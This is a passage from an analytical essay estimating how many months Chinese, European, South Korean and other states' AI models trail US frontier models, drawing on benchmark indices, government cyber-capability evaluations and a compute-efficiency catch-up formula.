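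Some of that variation comes from release dates. A backward-looking gap grows by one month every month until the follower releases something better, and then it drops suddenly, so an estimate made on the day of a big Chinese launch will be lower than one made the week before. On Epoch's scores, four leading Chinese models from the second half of 2025 scored between 144.6 and 145.3, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. The last of the four, DeepSeek-V3.2, came out in December and still scored lower than OpenAI's o3, released in April.

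Epoch AI's comparisons of open-weight and closed models give shorter lags. It put the average lag at three months and about 7 points in October 2025, and at four months and 8 points in early 2026. These numbers often appear in articles about China because the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. But the open-weight group also includes American models and leaves out Chinese models whose weights are private, so these comparisons only roughly measure the gap between the countries.

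The US government measures the lag itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out, meaning that the questions weren't public and developers could not easily have trained on them. One was PortBench, a CAISI-built test in which the model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The other was a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which test abstract reasoning.

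CAISI's method is similar to Epoch's but simpler. It works with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gives every task the same slope, so a model's chance of success depends only on how far its ability exceeds the task's difficulty. It weights all five fields equally. CAISI then rescales the results so that an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance.

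DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI says it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results.

In July CAISI reported a shorter lag for a newer model from Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. At cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Two months earlier CAISI had reported a lag of eight months, but two evaluations of different models at different points in the release cycle are not enough to show that China is catching up.

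#### Cyber tasks

Independent testers have studied cyber capability more than most fields, because governments worry that anyone can use open-weight models for attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in software, with five attempts at each. It also put them in simulated computer networks to see how far they could carry an attack on their own. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models. Open-weight models had been six to ten months behind for most of 2025.

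GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven months behind on its networks, where the model has to keep a plan going over many steps. AISI trusts the short-task result more because it has many more short tasks than networks. It warns against applying its results to other capabilities, and it doesn't claim that open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

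Kimi K3 had not repeated that jump by July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together a week after it launched and supposedly erased America's lead. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to between steps 28 and 29. In another test, models had to turn known weaknesses in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The assessment was preliminary, though, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability comes from the browser test alone.

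In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch found a similar lag of seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The two tests are very different, so this is modest evidence that a lag of around half a year is not limited to one field.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
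| Epoch AI | Best US and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models, estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months backward, 8.6 to 11 forward |
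| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

All of these lags are backward-looking except scaling01's 8.6 to 11 months.

### How a gap of 3 per cent can also be a gap of months

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, said that Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind American ones. Mint reports that the claim is based on a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is just under 3 per cent of the Anthropic score. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported in July that the gap had fallen from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. According to the Korea Times, a report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI said that China appeared to be erasing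 the American lead.

Converting a difference in score into time requires knowing how fast the leader's score was rising. If the best score on LiveBench was rising by 0.4 points a month when it passed 81.1, the 3 per cent gap means DeepSeek was almost six months behind. If it was rising by 2 points a month, the same gap means DeepSeek was about five weeks behind.

Scores rise slowly when a test has become too easy. Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 have ECI scores of roughly 161 and 155.5. With a slope of 0.1, the formula from the first section gives models with those scores an expected 97.3 and 95.5 per cent on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 125, and 52.5 and 38.9 per cent on a hard one with a difficulty of 160. The models look almost equal on the easy benchmark, even though the underlying difference in capability is 5.5 points in both cases.

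CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same effect in practice. On one set of school mathematics competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On another set, GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1. An average weighted heavily towards mathematics would have shown a small gap, even with every score reported accurately.

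But this can't fully explain the LiveBench result. A score in the low eighties leaves plenty of room for improvement, and with a slope of 0.1 the difference between 81.1 and 83.4 would correspond to only 1.6 ECI points, or between one and two months of progress. The true lag would be longer than that if LiveBench's questions vary so much in difficulty that its average rises slowly even when models improve quickly, which may be the case. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may also be better at what LiveBench tests than at other things. The 3 per cent difference is consistent with a lag of half a year, but it is some evidence for a shorter one.

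The fall from 9 per cent to 3 per cent in five months deserves some weight too, because the test was the same throughout. But only three of the 15 models in the LiveBench ranking were Chinese, and Bloomberg Intelligence warned that rankings can change quickly.

### Why the estimates differ

**Choice of benchmarks.** Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent. None tested cybersecurity, biology or work with very long documents, and few tested serious mathematics.

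Independent indices have the same problem to a lesser degree. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, on which scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI, the model was about five months behind on the same day. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general capability. That seems right for this argument, since transformative AI would have to do well at hard and unfamiliar work. If the Artificial Analysis trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, whereas the ECI trends never crossed.

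Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, and a model that has seen the questions will score better than it should. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. If the private tests are closer to the truth, the gap is almost twice what public tests show. CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek's own results also suggests that public tests understate the gap.

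Private tests may overstate the lag, however. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The true effect of public questions is therefore probably somewhat less than twofold.

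Nearly all the measurements count from the day a company releases a model. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Counting from then would raise scaling01's forward-looking estimates from 8.6–11 months to 10–12.4 months. A fair comparison might raise them less, because the February version may not have been the one released, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how long its staff had Kimi K3 before July. scaling01 thinks that American companies test more thoroughly before release, and that this could hide about another month of their lead.

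scaling01 also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models that summer because they were unsure how the government would treat releases with dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. If so, Chinese developers seemed to catch up partly because the Americans had stopped showing what they had. This kind of error could become larger as models become more dangerous. The decisive period begins when transformative AI exists, and the public might not learn of it until months later.

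A score also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Two countries with equally good models would be in very different positions if one could run a million copies and the other only a hundred thousand. scaling01 gives this as a further reason to think the measured gaps understate the American lead.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the American rules on chip exports, and its results have been useful to politicians. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST, the agency that houses it, quoted the Secretary of Commerce as saying that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI reports with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had stayed about the same.

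It is harder to tell which way an American official would want to bias the figure, because a large lead suggests that present policy is working and a small one helps to justify tighter export controls. Suspecting bias is reasonable, but CAISI's results show little sign of it and fit those of others fairly well. Its estimate of a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 is below Epoch's long-run average, and AISI, which answers to a different government, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks.

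Moonshot, DeepSeek and the Chinese state all have an interest in looking close to the frontier. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Communist Party-owned China Daily, led with the 3 per cent figure. American companies have mixed interests. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that democracies can slow down AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows, which makes the size of the gap relevant to how much they can regulate it. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing a race leads people to believe any evidence suggesting that China is catching up, even when benchmarks keep showing it months behind.

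### The position in late November 2026

The most recent reports put China further behind than the summer's headlines did. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, says the lag could reach nine months. That figure is a projection, although people could easily quote it as a measurement. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models and assumes that tighter controls on chips and distillation will slow Chinese developers. The same article presents Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in general intelligence, but Epoch measured only cyber capability.

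The current scores show a large gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, which is 28 per cent lower. Less than two months earlier, Bloomberg Intelligence had reported a gap of 3 per cent, but that figure came from a different test, and Anthropic had released a new model in between. Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the 18-point gap is not directly comparable with the July results. Still, this is the index on which Chinese models had looked strongest, and in July its trend lines showed them closing in on American models.

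A reasonable estimate for late 2026 puts China's best public models five to nine months behind American ones on broad tests, looking backward. The forward-looking gap is probably longer, perhaps eight to twelve months, if American companies keep improving at least as fast as Chinese ones. The second range depends heavily on scaling01's trend lines, which project that Moonshot will match Mythos Preview around 23 December. If no Chinese model has done so by the spring, the lag is longer than even the 11-month estimate.

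## How far behind other states are

The argument leaves out every state except the United States and China, but much less is known about how far behind the others are. A state's lag is often that of a single company, which for Europe is the French developer Mistral.

Premise 2 concerns a state's development lag, the time it would need to build a model. The state's access lag can be much shorter.

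| State | Leading or well-known model trained there | When the frontier was at that level | Known AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mistral Large 4 (November 2026) | December 2025 or a little later | About 5% of the world total, in a partial dataset |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's Gemini, if it counts as British | At the frontier in November 2025 | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with about 5,400 AI chips |
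| South Korea | Motif 3 (August 2026) | Between August 2025 and February 2026 | About 1,000 state-funded chips for each of three developers |
| Gulf states | Falcon (United Arab Emirates) | – | The Emirates may import up to 500,000 chips a year |
| India | Sarvam AI's models | – | A government scheme with more than 38,000 chips |
| Russia | GigaChat, YandexGPT | – | – |
| Iran | – | – | – |
| North Korea | – | – | – |

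A dash means the rankings and datasets behind this table contain no figure for that state. It doesn't mean the state is far behind, although several states marked with a dash probably are.

### Europe and Britain

The estimate that European companies are 6 to 12 months behind rests on one model, Mistral's Magistral Medium. Negele and colleagues drew the estimate from results published by Artificial Analysis and ran no tests of their own. Magistral Medium scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 85.1 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88 for Claude Opus 4.1.

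The paper gives 6 to 12 months as Europe's lag behind both the best American models and the best Chinese ones. The same range can't be right for both, because the paper also puts China 3 to 6 months behind the United States. If the range describes the lag behind the American models, Europe was between zero and nine months behind China. The paper's literature search ended in November 2025, so the figure is a year old.

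Epoch AI's index shows a similar lag for an earlier Mistral model. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* lists a score of 133 for that model, which was released in May 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scores 136.6 on the index, so Mistral Medium 3 was at least eight months behind when it came out.

Mistral has since released a much stronger model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 1.05 trillion parameters, which became generally available on 5 November. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* reports that a preview version scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 34 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 14 for Mistral's Medium 3.5.

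CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025. If Mistral Large 4 is at least as good as GLM-5.2, it was no more than 11 months behind at release. This estimate combines two different sets of tests and could easily be wrong by a few months. The real lag could well be longer, since trailing models have tended to look better on Artificial Analysis's index than on CAISI's tests. Artificial Analysis later gave the same preview a score of 25, presumably because it had changed its method.

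The jump from 14 to 38 shows how much Europe's measured lag depends on one company's releases. If Mistral went bankrupt or an American company bought it, Europe's lag could grow just as suddenly.

Britain's position depends on whether Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, counts as British. Epoch AI lists DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro as British in one dataset and American in another. The model came out in November 2025 with a score of about 153.5, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If Gemini is British, Britain was a frontier state that month, and Epoch's finding that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States is false.

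It makes sense to count Google DeepMind's models as American, because this argument depends on which government could make the company act. The US government has more power over it than Britain does because it can give orders to Google, which owns the chips and sells the models. But British law applies to the London office and its staff, so Britain has some legal power over a frontier developer, which the other states in the table lack. Britain has no other developer in the same class.

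### South Korea

In August 2026 South Korea had the best model from outside the United States and China. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reports that Motif 3, from the start-up Motif Technologies, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, and that Artificial Analysis called the country a "clear third". OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* puts the best Korean model 16 points behind the world's leading model, down from 19 at the government's previous evaluation. Europe may have retaken third place since then, because Mistral Large 4's preview ranks above GLM-5.2, which ranked above Motif 3's preview in July.

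Motif says it is three to five months behind the leading models, according to 서's *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"* (2026). The same article reports that Motif's July preview had the same index score as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Motif was about five months behind in July if V4 Pro was as good as DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested, which would fit its claim, but more than 11 months behind if CAISI's less favorable results were right. The final version, released in August, scored three points higher and may be a little closer.

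Motif built the model in five months with about 30 developers and some 700 chips. In that time, 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips can do about 8 × 10²⁴ calculations, if each does 2 × 10¹⁵ a second and training uses 40 per cent of that. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5 and, with much less certainty, that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. So Korea gave a start-up enough compute to train something like a Chinese model from early 2026, but this was only about a sixtieth of what the largest American training runs may have used.

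In August the government eliminated Motif from the programme that supplied those chips. Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* explains that most of the marks were for usability and practical applications, where Motif did worse than its rivals. The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 B200s for six months, which costs roughly 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team. The science ministry also wants a new scheme that would let Korean developers compete with frontier companies. The scheme may narrow the lag, but the ministry had not secured a budget for it by August.

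### The Gulf, India, Russia, Iran and North Korea

The Gulf states have access to far more chips than one would expect from their models. Negele and colleagues report a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi and an agreement under which the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. That is more than 160 times what South Korea is giving its three teams. But according to press reports in May 2025, only about a fifth of the chips would go to G42, an Emirati company, and most of the rest would go to American companies. The Emirates would need those companies' consent to train a model on their chips, and the US government could stop further deliveries.

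The best-known Emirati models are the Falcon series, from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi. Falcon 180B, from 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text. Its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations by the rule of thumb from the first section. The Emirates could therefore pay for a large training run three years ago, but a 2023 model doesn't show how far behind they are now. Saudi Arabia had one entry in Stanford University's list of notable models for 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Exaone 3.5, Stanford 'AI Index Report' Korea's Only AI Model*.

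India has several developers, with Sarvam AI among the best known, and a government scheme that rents out chips at subsidised prices. Russia has GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and YandexGPT. Epoch AI also keeps a list of notable models, chosen for reasons such as record results, heavy use or many citations. Segye Ilbo reports that in August only the United States, China and South Korea had models on the 2026 list. That suggests India and Russia were well behind, but it doesn't show how far, since a model that misses the list could be six months behind or three years behind.

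It is even harder to estimate how far behind Iran and North Korea are. Neither is known for a large general model of its own, and American export controls prevent both from buying advanced chips legally. Either could have a secret programme, but a very advanced one is unlikely because getting near the frontier would take thousands of smuggled chips and a lot of electricity.

In the dataset that Negele and colleagues use, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance, China 14 and the EU nearly 5. That leaves about 6 per cent for everyone else, including Britain, South Korea and Japan, so no country besides the United States and China has more than roughly 6 per cent. But the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and overrepresents those that governments own, so a country's actual share could be several times the listed one.

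### Using a model built elsewhere

States can get a capability by subscribing to a model, downloading one or building one, and the fastest of these determines their access lag:

$$A = \min(S,\ W + H,\ F)$$

$S$ is the wait for a subscription, $W$ is the wait until someone publishes a good enough open-weight model, $H$ is the extra time needed to find the hardware, and $F$ is the development lag. For a British ministry, $S$ is usually close to zero. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some American models before release, so for a few officials the lag is negative.

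OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Iran, so $S$ is effectively infinite for an Iranian ministry, except for any access its staff can get through foreign accounts. Suppose Chinese developers need eight months to match the American leader and publish the weights immediately, and Iran needs two more months to find chips. Iran then has an access lag of ten months, even if building its own model would take ten years.

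A state can download an open-weight model almost immediately once its weights are public. Kimi K3's weights became public on 27 July 2026, 11 days after the model was announced, according to Northflank (2026), a cloud company. But a state that relies on open weights is only as close to the frontier as the best open-weight model, which Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put four to seven months behind.

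**Hardware.** Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model made up of many small "experts". The model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but the next token may need a different set, so the operator has to keep all 2.8 trillion in memory. At four bits per parameter they would take up 1.4 terabytes, and the actual files take up about 1.56. A GB300, one of Nvidia's best chips, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it takes six to hold the model. The software needs at least eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more for regular service.

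Any state can afford 64 of these chips, though most universities and hospitals can't. At the price South Korea pays, renting 64 B200s for six months would cost about 2.6 billion won, or less than $2 million. Poorer users have to accept a weaker model. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

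Hardware is a bigger obstacle for a state that wants to use a model widely. Suppose, to take a made-up figure, that 64 chips could run 2,000 copies of an AI worker at once. A government that wanted a million copies would then need 32,000 chips, which is more than ten times what South Korea has given its three teams. A sanctioned state could hardly smuggle in that many unnoticed. Whatever the true figure is, the number of chips needed grows in proportion to the number of copies.

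Both routes depend on foreign decisions. An American company can end a subscription, and a Chinese one can stop publishing weights, perhaps on Beijing's orders if its models become dangerous enough. Ryu Je-myung, South Korea's vice-minister of science, gave this dependence as a reason for the country to build its own models. OhmyNews quotes him as saying that export controls serving the interests of the countries that build the models are becoming a reality.

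Access also makes it harder to tell which models a country has built itself. K2 Think, an Emirati model from 2025, and a version of YandexGPT both started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. If a developer spends a month improving a downloaded model, the result may score close to the frontier without showing that the country could have built it from scratch. Motif says it designed its own architecture and did not adapt a foreign model, so its result is better evidence of what South Korea can do.

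Access to a model doesn't let a state decide how OpenAI trains its next one, so a short lag in access doesn't refute premise 2, although it does affect who can misuse models.

### The problem with including China and excluding Europe

On a backward-looking measure, China's best public models are probably five to nine months behind American ones. The estimate for Europe is six to twelve months, and Mistral Large 4 falls within that range. If an eight-month lag is enough to exclude a state, it may exclude China as well as Europe. If not, Europe and South Korea may also belong in the comparison.

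Someone could reply that China is probably still ahead of Europe, and that the cut-off happens to fall between them. Suppose every value in each range is equally likely and the two lags are independent. China is then ahead with a probability of about 81 per cent. But the argument also needs the decisive period to last longer than China's lag and end before Europe's. For a period of $D$ months, with $D$ between 6 and 9, the probability of that is

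$$\frac{D-5}{4} \times \frac{12-D}{6}.$$

The probability that lag alone separates China from Europe peaks at only 51 per cent, when the decisive period, $D$, is 8.5 months. It is 25 per cent for a six-month period and zero for a period shorter than five months or longer than twelve. The maximum is no higher if the two lags rise and fall together.

The ranges for China and Europe are crude, and better data could separate them. They also measure only past lags. If American progress speeds up, both China and Europe will fall further behind. China might lose less ground because it has more chips and researchers to respond with, but then the argument would rest on its resources rather than its lag. Past data don't separate the two any more clearly. Epoch AI found that China's lag has been as long as 14 months since 2023, which is longer than the top of Europe's present range.

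### What else could separate China

Advocates of concentration can avoid this problem by giving a different reason for including China, the obvious one being size. The compute and talent figures in this table come from Negele and colleagues, and the counts of notable models from Stanford's list.

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing performance | 75% | 14% | 5% (EU) |
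| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 (all French) |
| Where top AI researchers worked, 2022 | More than half | 12% | 8% on the continent, 8% in Britain |

**Compute and talent.** China has almost three times the EU's share of compute, but the United States has more than five times China's, so a cut-off that excludes Europe could as easily exclude China. More of the top researchers also worked in Europe, including Britain, than in China. Negele and colleagues also say that China "hosts" 47 per cent of the world's top researchers, which contradicts the 12 per cent figure. The 47 per cent is probably the share who come from China. Many of them could return, which would help China a great deal, but they hadn't done so by 2022.

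**Spending** sets China apart more clearly. Chatham House expected Chinese AI investment of $98 billion in 2025, close to the $110 billion it gives for private investment in the United States. EU start-ups received about 6 per cent of the $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024, or roughly $2 billion. The European figure leaves out spending by established companies and governments, so the real difference is smaller, though probably still large. France has announced plans for €109 billion of AI infrastructure, which would make Europe a much larger investor in AI if the money arrives within a few years.

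China has at least five companies with strong models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax, and Europe has one. The difference is growing. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports 30 notable Chinese models for 2025, twice as many as the year before. A country's lag is the lag of its best company, so having several companies protects it against one of them failing. If each company had an independent 30 per cent chance of being within six months of the frontier when transformative AI arrived, a country with five companies would have an 83 per cent chance of having at least one that close. Real companies share suppliers and copy each other's methods, so the advantage is smaller than that, but it is still a good reason to expect China to stay closer to the frontier than Europe, even when their current lags are similar.

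The lag of other states also affects how much competitive pressure American companies feel. France's Mistral had revenue of about $30 million in 2024, while OpenAI was earning at a rate of $10 billion a year by mid-2025. An American executive is unlikely to cut safety testing because of competition from Mistral.

**State capacity.** The Chinese government can tell its companies to share data and can plan power stations and data centres together. In the EU, approval for a new data centre takes about four years on average, and the 27 member states still control defence and national security. The EU's AI Office has unusual legal powers over frontier companies but started with a budget of only €46 million. Beijing could therefore more easily speed up its developers in an emergency, or make them stop if it signed an agreement. But Britain and France have capable governments and are much smaller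 than China, so state capacity can only be part of the reason.

**Deterrence and retaliation.** China could threaten great harm if it thought an American AI project was about to leave it helpless. It has nuclear weapons, can attack computer networks, and could blockade Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. It showed that it can also retaliate economically in October 2025, when it announced strict controls on exports of rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States then agreed to suspend a rule extending its export controls to more Chinese companies, and China suspended most of the new mineral controls. An American government that wants to use a lead in AI has to consider how China would respond, even if Chinese models are a year behind.

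This is probably the best reason for including China, and it doesn't depend on model lag. But it also applies to states that the argument was supposed to leave out. Russia has about as many nuclear warheads as the United States and could threaten to attack data centres or undersea cables. The Netherlands could stop ASML from supplying and servicing its machines, but would find that threat much harder to carry out, since ASML depends on American parts and the country depends on American protection. Russia has no such dependence, so anyone who includes China because it can retaliate needs a further reason to leave Russia out.

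## Catching up through computing power and better algorithms

A follower with fewer chips than the leader can still build what the leader has built, but it must wait until better methods make that cheap enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an early example. Training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Someone with only $5 to spend was therefore about four years behind someone with $1,000.

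The same reasoning gives an estimate of the forward-looking gap before the follower closes it. The estimate requires only two or three numbers, but researchers disagree about all of them.

### The waiting time

Suppose the leader trains a model with compute $C$, and the follower has $k$ times less. If the compute needed to reach that model's capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, it will be $C/g^t$ after $t$ years. The follower can build its own version when this has fallen to the amount it has:

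$$\frac{C}{g^t} = \frac{C}{k}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}.$$

A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute waits about 2.5 years if $g$ is 3, 1.5 years if $g$ is 6, and 0.7 years if $g$ is 60.

Most followers also get more compute while they wait. If the follower's compute grows by a factor of $h$ each year, the wait becomes

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g + \ln h}.$$

Even a follower with a fixed budget can buy more compute over time, because the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled roughly every two years. The compute used to train the largest models grew much faster, and Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that it doubled about every six months from 2010, or fourfold a year. If a follower kept up that pace and $g$ were 3, its wait for $k = 16$ would fall from 2.5 years to 13 months.

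Because of the logarithms, each doubling of the leader's advantage adds the same number of months to the follower's wait, a little over three with $g = 3$ and $h = 4$. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute therefore has to quadruple its compute to halve its wait. 80,000 Hours likens the benefit that Chinese companies get from distillation to having four times as many chips.

The formula assumes that compute is the follower's only obstacle. A real follower also needs data, engineers and knowledge of the better methods, and its training run may take months.

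### How fast the compute requirement falls

For image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which makes $g$ about 2.5. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that $g$ was about 3. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and only covered pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains in later stages, for example by training models to reason through problems, so 3 is probably too low for the whole process. In 2025, Ho and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that $g$ was about 6. A separate analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gave 16 to 60.

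These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some researchers measure progress at the frontier, which is how much improved methods add to what the leader can do with a given amount of compute. To do so, they have to estimate what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it. They usually train models of several sizes with the same method and extrapolate. Ho and colleagues relied on only 12 models for this step in 2025, all from Meta's Llama families, and their result depends heavily on those models.

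Catch-up progress is easier to observe. Measuring it means comparing the first model to reach a given score with later models that reached it using less compute. Ho and colleagues got a median of about 10 this way, with individual results from 2 to 400, and considered the method unreliable.

The analysis that gave 16 to 60 used this method with more models. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it fitted a line through the models that set a new record for the least training compute. The median across the scores was 16 and a weighted average was 57, but the results for individual scores ran from 2 to about 30,000, so the average is not very reliable. One problem was that xAI's Grok 3 used an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with perhaps a tenth as much, which looks like a tenfold advance in a week. Excluding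 Grok 3 and another model that used a lot of compute lowers the average to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

A comparison between two models from Alibaba's Qwen series suggests that rapid gains in compute efficiency are at least possible. The later model came out seven and a half months after the earlier one, used about a tenth of the compute and did better on most tests. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold gain in efficiency per year. But Alibaba had its own earlier models to learn from, and one pair of models from one company can't establish a general rate.

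Catch-up progress should be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know that the capability is achievable, often know roughly how to achieve it, and can train on the outputs of models that already have it. Other factors only make $g$ look larger than it is. Developers may tune newer models for the benchmarks, and reasoning models do more of their calculation when they answer, so some of the computation saved in training is needed later, when the model is used. The price of using AI suggests a lower rate. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed only a threefold fall to better algorithms.

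The analysis also counted mostly pre-training compute. That probably made little difference for models from before late 2025, but it matters more now. According to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

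How long a follower waits depends on catch-up progress, so the higher estimates are the relevant ones, but they already include the benefit of learning from other companies' models. Setting $g$ at 60 and then subtracting several months for distillation counts that benefit twice. If distillation is excluded, a value of $g$ between 3 and 16 seems more reasonable.

### The 13-month estimate

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about a sixteenfold advantage in compute, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, the institute expects this advantage alone to give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.

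For $k = 16$ and a wait of 13 months, the formula gives $g \times h$ of about 13. If Chinese compute weren't growing at all, $g$ would be 13, close to the bottom of the 16 to 60 range. If Chinese compute doubled every year, $g$ would be 6.5, and if it quadrupled, $g$ would be a little over 3. The 13-month estimate is therefore compatible with all the lower estimates of $g$ and doesn't help choose between them.

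China's measured lag has averaged seven months. ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies hold back finished models for longer. The institute attributes the difference between 13 months and the measured lag to distillation, which it thinks recovers about 6.5 months. This explanation fits well, but so do others, since the size of the compute gap is also uncertain.

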